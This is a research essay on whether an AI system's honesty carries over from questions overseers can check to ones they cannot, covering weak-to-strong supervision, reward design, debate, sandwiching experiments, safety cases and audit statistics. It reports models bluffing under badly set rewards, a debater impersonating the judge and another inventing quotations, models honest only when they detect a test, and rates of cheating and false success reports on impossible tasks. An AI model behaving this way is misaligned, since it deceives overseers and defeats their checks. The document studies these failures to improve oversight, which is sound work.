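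"Deception" may be too strong a word. When a supervisor is only 55% sure, its label hardly favors either answer, so a competing reward can easily determine the student's answer even if the student has no model of what its supervisor knows. This can't be the full explanation, because the pattern also appeared when the student received only the supervisor's choices, without its probabilities. In neither case had the students learned to lie, and the task was to avoid harm rather than tell the truth. But an overseer should worry about the result whatever the cause, because the errors are concentrated where the overseer is least able to notice them.

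Yang and colleagues also tried training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about. This is close to leaving out the uncheckable examples, and it did not reduce the deception score. The examples that favored helpfulness stayed in the training data, so the experiment suggests that clean labels on checkable cases may not keep a model honest on the other cases when it is also trained toward a competing goal. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the score somewhat.

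A later paper, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), tested four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two sets of human preferences. It measured the share of the student's errors in which the student was confident and the supervisor was unsure. Of the quantities compared, the variance of the student's scores was most closely associated with this share. An overseer can calculate that variance without correct labels, so it could be a useful warning sign. But some of the association may be built in, because a model that often gives extreme scores has both a high variance and more chances to be confidently wrong.

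*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a compromise between training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and leaving examples out. A classifier estimates whether the strong model already knows each answer, and training uses the weak label only when it seems not to. The method worked in all the reported experiments, but it relies on the strong model to indicate honestly what it knows. The paper acknowledges that the classifier might become unreliable if strong models deceive weak ones.

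In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a weaker model trained for honesty supervises what a stronger model writes. The usual method would instead train the stronger model on a fixed set of the weaker model's answers. Supervising the stronger model's own writing at least directs the corrections at its own dishonesty, which Marks considers necessary for honesty training to work. The weaker model still has to recognize that dishonesty, and a rare exception can matter here too, as Liu and colleagues found when shortcut features were more reliable in one model's data than in the other's.

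### Paying for an answer without verifying it

For some questions with two possible answers, only one answer can be checked. A model can prove that a program is faulty by giving an input that makes it fail, but it has no similar way to prove that a program is correct. The overseer could give a fixed reward for "correct" without verifying it, and a different reward for "faulty" if a checker confirms that the model's input makes the program fail.

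Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Let b be the certain payment for "correct", r the payment for an accepted failing input, and p the chance that the checker accepts the input a model offers for a faulty program. On a faulty program, "correct" always earns b, and an honest attempt earns pr on average. The attempt therefore pays better when

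pr/b > 1

If p is 0.77, r must be more than about 1.3 times b (1/0.77 ≈ 1.3). If the overseer rewards both answers equally, training favors the bluff on every faulty program where the model's attempts sometimes fail.

The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and strengthens the answers that earn more than the group's average. If k of n answers are bluffs, the average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the reward for each kind of answer gives the expected push on each:

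- bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

The two always have opposite signs, so in every mixed group the expected push is toward whichever kind of answer earns more reward. A group with only one kind of answer gives no push toward either kind. If the model eventually gives only bluffs, it no longer offers any failing inputs for the reward to strengthen.

Giving no reward for the answer "correct" would remove the incentive to bluff, but also any incentive to give that answer about programs that are correct. The overseer cannot tell the honest answers from the bluffs, so it has to give both some reward.

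Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on Python programs, school mathematics and logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language. Each puzzle gives the model facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a conclusion follows. It received a reward of b for claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, and r for showing that it doesn't by listing everything that does. Across seven combinations of model and task, every run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving the honest answer more than 20% of the time. In most runs with pr/b well below 1, that rate ended near zero.

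The mathematics task let the model answer "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost λ, and "I don't know" earned 0. By the same rule, the model will keep answering only if λ is less than p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 at the tested model's accuracy of 70.1%. An overseer who sets a harsher penalty to get careful answers may get a model that answers "I don't know" to every question.

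### A race between bluffing and skill

The rule uses the success rate from before training, but that rate can rise during training. Just below the threshold, bluffs start to replace honest attempts, while the remaining honest attempts get better. If the success rate rises enough before honest attempts disappear, honesty recovers.

This happened on the easier Datalog puzzles, where p started at 0.77. When pr/b started at 0.95, honesty first dropped sharply in all four runs, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then p had reached 0.86 or 0.87, raising pr/b to about 1.06. One of two runs recovered when pr/b started at 0.93, and none did when it started at 0.80.

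To confirm that improvement made the difference, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery. It gave a reward of r to a random 77% of attempts, valid or not, so the average reward was the same at the start but better attempts received nothing extra. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the real checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. So an overseer who checks only a sample of certificates and gives the rest the average reward would lose part of this benefit.

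Above the threshold, honesty can still fall at first. On a correct program no failing input exists, so training quickly teaches the model to say "correct" there. An update on one program also shifts the model's verdicts on others, so some of this push reaches the faulty programs. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition for a single training step as

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on faulty programs, weighted toward those on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ is the strength of the push from the correct programs. Once the model nearly always says "correct" about the correct programs, κ shrinks toward zero and the original condition applies again.

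The early dip was slight on the easier puzzles but severe on programs, where κ began at about 1. With pr/b at 1.25, the share of faulty programs that one model caught fell from 66% to 0% before recovering to 39%. Someone who stopped that run after 30 steps would have concluded that the reward had taught the model to bluff permanently. When the researchers trained the same model only on faulty programs, the dip disappeared, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program faulty.

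### Paying too much, and cutting the payment later

A large r makes honest attempts attractive, but the push toward "faulty" can then spill over to correct programs. The results for both code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3.5, show the tradeoff:

| pr/b | Faulty programs called faulty (Qwen / Phi) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen / Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% / 65% | 80% / 74% |
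| 0.95 | 0% / 3% | 100% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 49% | 97% / 94% |
| 2 | 74% / 66% | 79% / 78% |
| 3 | 93% / 87% | 45% / 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models labeled about half of the correct programs faulty. With equal numbers of faulty and correct programs, the Qwen model's overall accuracy would be 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Even the best reward setting therefore improved accuracy only slightly, and its main benefit was preventing the collapse that a worse setting caused.

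p also differs from fault to fault. Suppose it is 0.77 for ordinary crashes but 0.2 for faults that involve two distant parts of a program. An attempt at the harder kind is then worthwhile only if r is more than 5b. That puts the ratio for ordinary crashes above 3.85, well beyond the level at which the code models began to label correct programs faulty. If the model detects a fault but cannot demonstrate it, p is zero, and no value of r makes an attempt worthwhile.

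Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward r and lowering it once the model's skill has improved. The overseer trains with pr/b above 1, measures p again, and then lowers r only as far as keeps the ratio above 1. They tried this on harder Datalog puzzles, where p started at 0.66. With r at 1.39 times b, the initial ratio was 0.92. Three runs with this r fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended between 20% and 47%. Three others started from a model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which had raised p to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07. These runs never fell below 67% honest.

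The collapsed models also seem to have kept the information they stopped reporting. A probe trained on the easier-puzzle model before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of puzzle afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so an overseer using the original cutoff would have misclassified most of the puzzles on which the models were bluffing.

These models were all small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, and were trained for at most 200 steps at a time. Each result for programs comes from a single run. The researchers had working checkers and knew which programs were faulty, so they could measure p on a fair sample. An overseer can measure it only on faults that someone has already found, which are probably easier to demonstrate than the rest.

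### Matching the choice to the question

The best choice depends partly on whether a false answer can be exposed. For programs, the overseer can reward the model for finding inputs that make the program fail, and keep the reward for answering "no faults" low enough that searching is still worthwhile. No similar proof exists for the tone of a French sentence, so the overseer can only check answers for coherence or leave the question out. Weak labels make more sense when the supervisor's errors follow no pattern, because such errors are harder for a student model to copy. Another option is OpenAI's confessions method, in which admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

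None of these studies compares all four choices on the same questions. An overseer could make that comparison by hiding the labels of 200 of the 600 checkable questions, training one copy of the model under each choice, and scoring the copies on similar new questions. The hidden questions need to include some that the overseer first got wrong, like the 20 whose answers a later crash revealed, in order to expose a copy that only predicts the overseer's answers.

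## Making more cases checkable

An overseer can also reduce the number of questions that nobody can check. Suppose an AI assistant reads the long program, points to line 40,000 and supplies an input that should make the program crash. The overseer would never have found this fault, but can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes, without having to trust the assistant. Scalable oversight relies on cases like this, where confirming something is much easier than finding it.

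In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose assistance lets the overseer settle 250 of the 400 unchecked ones, including 70 of the 100 that the overseer would have misjudged alone. Training on these 250 would penalize a model for repeating the unaided overseer's mistakes. Alternatively, the overseer could train only on the original 600 and use the 250 to audit whether honesty carries over. A model that predicts the unaided overseer's answers would get 28% of the 250 wrong, so it would have less than a one in ten million chance of answering a random 50 of them without an error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest that auditing this way may be more efficient than training directly on the assisted verdicts.

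Both uses require the assisted verdicts to be right, and neither exposes a model that predicts what the *assisted* overseer will conclude.

### The sandwiching experiment

Researchers can test whether assistance leads to correct verdicts if someone else knows the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants at some task but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the specialists' only role is to mark the results at the end.

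In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using answer keys instead of specialists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY, and could freely question a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. For QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

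| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone at its best. Their notes suggest that some of the gain came from finding things they could check. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, to see whether the answers conflicted.

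The resulting labels would still contain many mistakes. On MMLU, answers that received the weighted vote's maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. The feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant in each of the two groups of five, because both had outperformed the model without its help.

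### Adding an opponent

That assistant defended wrong answers without being told to. In a setup called consultancy, a model is told which answer to argue for, and a judge decides whether to believe it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study with human judges, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

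Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to give the judge an opponent's view as well. For the long program, a debate could go as follows:

1. One model, Alice, answers that the program has no faults.
2. A second model, Bob, disputes this and names the part of the program that he says is faulty.
3. Alice defends that part. Bob narrows the dispute to one function, then to line 40,000, and supplies an input.
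4. The judge runs the program on that input and decides only whether it crashes.
5. The winner earns the reward, and training repeats the game with many other questions.

If each step divides the part of the program still in dispute into ten, five steps narrow 100,000 lines to one, whereas a full examination would cover all of them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) compare such a debate to a game of Go between strong players, which is evidence about which moves are best even though it follows only one path through the possible moves. The comparison depends on the debaters being strong. If Bob is poor at choosing where to look, his defeat is weak evidence about the parts he didn't dispute.

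### How much debate helps a judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

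The gain is less impressive because the judges started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the final score a 95% range of roughly 47% to 68%. A larger pool, which included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, was right 61.3% of the time. The 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. An overseer could train on only these confident judgments, but a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

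Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge, who could see the whole task, decided whether the solution was right. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard both the solver and the critic than when they heard only the solver. The other two pairings showed no clear difference. In the three pairings that improved,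 judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts before a critic's opinion was available, and in 16% to 31% afterward. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement.

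Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. An overseer can look for the second condition by reading the judge's verdicts, but needs known answers to tell whether the critic is better than the judge. The overseer therefore has to assume that the critic's advantage carries over to uncheckable cases.

### Training with debate

Those two studies used debate only to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to reward a model during training on mathematics problems, and kept the correct answers out of training. One network played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

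Without Bob, Alice learned to include comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions did this. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when training used the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with Bob, so the overseer would not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

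But debate did not make Bob honest. The prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, yet late in training he rarely did, because he was rewarded when Alice lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and made false accusations. The same network became more accurate in one role while learning to bluff in the other, so honesty learned in debate may not spread to everything the model says.

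The results also depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They add that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what developers would have to show in order to rely on debate training. Their document is a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. By honesty, they mean accuracy. The argument rests on four claims:

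| Claim | What could make it false | Does it concern transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at the debate game | The agent avoids trying some winning strategies, so training never reinforces them | No |
| An agent that is good at the game is right most of the time | Arguments whose flaws nobody can find, or judges who make systematic mistakes | Yes, for the judges |
| The agent's error rate stays low in use | Questions in use differ from those in training | Yes, for the agent |
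| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | A few errors are enough to cause serious harm | No |

The third claim resembles the question of whether honesty carries over. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers continue debating the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and regularly retrain it on the results, rather than predict that its honesty will carry over. New questions would then become training cases soon after they arose, and the agent would only have to stay honest for short periods between retrainings.

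This works only if the judges are reliable on the new questions, so the second claim also assumes transfer. Developers can compare judges' verdicts with the truth in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do worse where nobody knows the truth. In those subjects, developers can only look for known biases and check that the verdicts seem reasonable. The plan also uses a model that imitates human judges, and that model could introduce its own errors. The safety case therefore relies less on the agent's honesty carrying over and more on the judges' accuracy doing so. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

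### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters revealed another problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computation to find. Suppose Alice supports "no faults" with 1,000 smaller claims, each covering a hundred lines of code. One of them is false, but nothing distinguishes it from the others. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still have only one chance in a thousand of disputing the false claim. If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, false arguments will often win, but a judge who distrusts every argument of this length will also reject true ones.

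The main proposed solution is *prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. In the example, he could give every claim 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so Alice's argument no longer establishes her conclusion.

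The same example shows a limitation of the method. If Bob gave each claim 99.99%, the chance that all were true would be about 90%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate would therefore decide the debate, and nobody could estimate the probabilities that precisely. The method needs small changes in the probabilities not to change the outcome, a condition Buhl and colleagues call stability. They say the protocol gives no answer on unstable questions. That is safe but leaves those questions unchecked, and "this long program has no faults" may well be one of them.

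Prover-estimator debate also doesn't stop Alice from using a word in different senses in different claims. An older version of debate with cross-examination does prevent this, and Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine the two. None of the experiments described above used prover-estimator debate, so the case for it is still mainly theoretical.

### Judgment and shared mistakes

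Even when both debaters can find every flaw, the last claim in a debate may not be easy to settle. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some questions remain matters of judgment however finely people divide them. Their main example is whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One smaller question within this might be how much an experiment on a different, specially built model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

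Their other objection is about combining the answers. Debate usually treats a conclusion as deduced from smaller claims. But an assessment of an AI system combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, whose errors may have a common cause. Ten papers that rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers. AI-generated research could make this worse because copies of one model have the same weights and training data.

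As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the faults in a set of programs cannot be detected by any reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the others. Each reviewer then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 20%, of all faults. An overseer who assumes that the reviewers' errors are all independent expects 0.2^3, or 0.8%, of faults to get past three reviewers. The true figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^3, or about 10.1%, and adding more reviewers never brings it below 10%. The same weakness affects the safety case's proposal to check important research papers with several debates and use only the papers that pass all of them.

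Using a mix of models as judges may help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Different models can still share blind spots, especially if they were trained on much of the same text.

### What would still need transfer?

In the 2021 discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano and the commenter who expected the French experiment to fail disagreed about how much people would still be unable to check with AI assistance. The commenter expected few or no important decisions that people could never get right, because AI could summarize the arguments on both sides, guide people through smaller questions and produce scientific insights that people could evaluate directly. On this view,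 developers would not need to use AI directly on questions that nobody could check.

Christiano usually thought along similar lines, but believed this would not be enough in some cases. People might get a lot of useful work out of AI before reaching that limit, but he wanted a method that would keep working however capable the models became. He suggested relying on transfer for the kinds of report where it seemed likely to work, and using those reports as evidence in debates about other questions. For example, if a model could reliably report what was happening inside a program, a judge could use those reports to assess a claim about the program's safety.

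The studies of debate don't settle this disagreement. They show that assistance can make more questions checkable, but they mostly use questions with known answers and don't measure how many important questions would remain uncheckable. Assistance may also make fewer questions checkable as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which, under every method tested, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

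The questions that remain uncheckable might also differ more from the training data than the original unchecked set did. This need not happen if questions differ only in difficulty. Suppose the 1,000 questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in difficulty, and the overseer can check those up to 60. The checked questions average 30 and the others 80. If assistance raises the limit to 85, the averages become 42.5 and 92.5, so the gap is still 50. But the average distance from the unchecked questions to the hardest checked one falls from 20 to 7.5, which should make transfer easier.

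But if the questions differ in kind, the ones left over may have much less in common with the training data. Of the original 400 questions, the 250 that became checkable might concern faults that an input can demonstrate, while the remaining 150 all concern weaknesses in the overall design that nobody can reduce to a single test. The training data would still have no examples of this second kind. Buhl and colleagues similarly note that some truths may be knowable only through intuition gained from many examples, which a debater cannot turn into a step-by-step argument.

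In the 2021 discussion, the commenter was also more pessimistic about the extreme case of asking what the lists of numbers that neural networks pass to each other mean. People who know no French can still use their general sense of grammar and the Latin roots French shares with English, but they have no such help with a network's internal signals and would find it harder even to invent consistency checks. Christiano was about as optimistic about this case as about French.

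A difference in kind would also make an audit misleading. The 250 questions were the ones assistance could settle, not a random sample of the original 400, so a model could answer all of them honestly and still fail on the other 150. If the assisted overseer would misjudge 30 of those 150, a model that predicts the assisted overseer would pass the audit and give up to 30 dishonest answers. That is far fewer than 100, but the dishonest share of the unchecked questions would fall only from 25% (100 of 400) to as much as 20% (30 of 150).

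A held-out test could measure this directly. Researchers would sort questions that specialists can answer into three groups: those that non-specialists judge correctly alone, those they judge correctly only with assistance, and those they misjudge even with assistance. They would train one copy of a model on the first group and another on the first two, then test both on the third. If the copy trained on two groups did no better, assistance would have made more questions checkable without improving transfer to the rest. None of the studies above included this comparison.

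## Deciding whether transfer has failed

A good or poor result doesn't always show whether honesty carried over. One commenter on the French experiment expected answers about tone to impress people but contain plausible errors, and was inclined to call that a failure. Someone who noticed only how impressive the same answers were might call them a success. An overseer can avoid this dispute by writing down what would count as failure before looking at the results.

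The overseer might say that transfer to long programs has failed if the model answers dishonestly at least two percentage points more often on those customers submit this year than on short, checkable ones. This definition specifies the questions, so nobody can drop the awkward ones later. Because it counts only dishonest answers, not all wrong ones, the overseer needs some evidence of what the model knows, such as from a probe. It compares the two rates because equal rates, such as 4% on both kinds of program, would indicate a problem with the model's training rather than with transfer.

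The overseer also has to decide in advance what to do about an unclear result. Suppose experts examine 300 answers about short programs and 300 about long ones, and find 3 dishonest answers in the first group and 12 in the second. The observed gap is 3 percentage points, but the true gap could be from about 0.5 to 5.5.

### Matching the pattern to a cause

The right response to a failure depends on its cause, and different causes leave different patterns in the results:

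| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors become more common as programs get harder, and neither probes nor other prompts bring out the right answer | The model lacks the knowledge | Supply the missing fact, such as the input that causes the crash, and ask again |
| Errors are concentrated where the overseer would also be wrong, although a probe finds the right answer | The model knows the answer but repeats the overseer's likely error | Change who the prompt says will review the answer, and use questions that later events have settled |
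| Errors go with a feature such as tidy comments | The model follows a shortcut feature | Edit the feature and leave the rest of the program alone |
| Errors are rare in tests and common in use | The model is honest only when it detects a test, or the questions in use are harder | Rerun real cases as tests, with and without the signs that mark a test |

A model that doesn't know an answer can still be honest by saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows why testers should count such admissions. On factual questions answered from memory, the model declined fewer questions than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A tester who counted only the incorrect answers might suspect that the model was withholding what it knew, when it may just have guessed more often.

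When a model gives the same wrong answer its overseer would give, it can be hard to tell whether the model is repeating the overseer's error or made its own. On a yes-or-no question that the overseer gets wrong, any wrong answer from the model matches the overseer's, whatever caused it. A match is more informative when the question has many possible answers. If the overseer would blame line 212 for a crash that line 40,000 causes, and the model also blames line 212, the match is probably not a coincidence. The same thing might still have misled both of them, such as an error message that points to line 212, so the tester should remove the message and ask again.

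### Conditions for relying on an easier task

When people cannot check the task they care about, they have to train the model on a different one. Bowkis and colleagues call these the true task and the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may have learned only to predict their results.

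Relying on a proxy requires three things to be true:

- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
- That connection survives the move from training to use.
- The good performance itself also survives the move.

With programs, the proxy task is answering honestly about short programs, which people can check, and the true task is answering honestly about long ones, which they cannot. A model that predicts the overseer's verdict can do well on short programs without being honest about long ones. A model that is honest only in tests will do well in testing and stop being honest when people start to use it.

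Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the shift to deployment, because developers can keep training a model on data from deployment. This helps less with honesty on questions people can't check, because the new data would still need correct labels. Whether models can recognize tests also matters, and evidence from late 2026 suggests they increasingly can.

The connection between the tasks is harder to establish. Bowkis and colleagues argue that transfer must be predictable or measurable. To predict it, researchers would need to understand generalization well enough to infer performance on the true task from the training proxy. To measure it, they would need a way to evaluate the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. The conflicting results on transfer from easy questions to hard ones suggest that reliable prediction is some way off.

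A more optimistic view is that developers can keep adding tasks with verifiable answers until the skills spread to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a source for this view. One argument for it is that models already write well, even though there is no exact test for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing well enough to reward it, so this success doesn't show that skills spread to tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

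Formal proofs give a better reason to expect honesty to carry over. A computer can check a proof that people would misjudge, and the model can be rewarded based on the computer's verdict. This penalizes a model for predicting human opinion, which ordinary labels on checkable cases cannot do. However, the model might learn only to produce whatever a verifier accepts, which doesn't determine what it will do when there is no verifier.

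Evidence from recent models gives mixed support to the optimistic view. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks. But in an exercise where teams used Mythos 5.2 on scientific projects, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, the model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement all around, so some skill may have carried over to tasks that are harder to check. However, the results concern the quality of the model's judgment and don't show whether it reported that judgment honestly.

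### Evidence that arrives later

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers later. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how unreliable human judgment has been in science. A model that predicted expert opinion in 1880 would have answered that the aether exists, and experts auditing the answer at the time would not have marked it wrong.

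A crash can later show that a model's answer about a program was false. Suppose a model reports no faults in 200 long programs, and 12 of them crash within a year because of faults in their code. Then at least 6% of the answers were false. If a fault causes a crash within a year only half the time, the real figure is probably nearer 12%. To find out whether the false answers were also dishonest, the overseer needs to know what the model had detected when it answered. Keeping a copy of the model and the exact prompt helps, because researchers can then examine the activations.

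If an outcome takes a year to arrive, people may have stopped using the model by then. Anthropic, for example, published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. Waiting can also be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a wrong answer about whether a new AI system is safe to release could lead to its release before anyone discovers the mistake.

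One suggestion is to use completed research as a faster source of known answers. An experimenter gives a model the early notes, documents and code from a finished project, asks it to continue the work or judge what the results mean, and compares its answer with what the researchers eventually found. The project must have finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, or the model may recall the result.

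Few projects will have finished after a new model's training cutoff. The cutoff for Mythos 5.1 is June 2026, so only about three months of research could qualify at the time of the September assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which leave more completed projects to choose from, but a newer model might behave differently. The questions in finished projects may also be easier to judge than those still open, since people managed to settle them.

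### How many answers to audit

Specialists with enough time can settle some questions that would be too expensive to check routinely. The overseer can draw a random sample of the model's unchecked answers and ask specialists to audit them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n audits all find no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

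p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 audits, p is 0.0099. Finding no failures in 300 random audits therefore puts the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A few failures raise the limit quickly:

| Failures found | Upper limit after 300 audits | Audits needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

The overseer should choose the number of audits in advance. Suppose the overseer plans 299 audits, finds one failure, and then does another 174 to try to meet the requirement for a single failure. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

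Strict audits also reject many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would get through 300 audits without a failure only 22% of the time. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no failures, which may be too many if each one requires weeks of expert work.

The limit applies only to the population the overseer sampled. Suppose 2% of the unchecked questions are about weaknesses in a program's overall design. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and six audits without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% on design questions. To bring that limit below 5%, the overseer would have to draw at least 59 design questions separately. The limit also doesn't cover a new version of the model, or the harder programs that customers may submit next year.

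The calculation assumes that specialists recognize every failure. If they miss half of them at random, 300 audits that find no failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If there is a kind of failure that no specialist can recognize, auditing puts no limit on how often it occurs. A model that predicts what specialists will conclude could therefore pass any number of audits.

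Audits have one advantage over ordinary tests if the overseer draws the sample from real use after the model has answered, because nothing in a question can then reveal whether someone will audit it. A model that has information about audits might still behave better in general, but it cannot limit its honest answers to the audited cases.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers can count false claims of success more easily when they know success is impossible. They give a model a programming task that has no honest solution, then record how often it tries to cheat the tests or falsely reports that it has finished. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues cited rates of 45% for cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for false reports by GPT-5.5.

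longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and *Reward Hacking*, two summaries of Anthropic's findings, also give cheating rates for runs with an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

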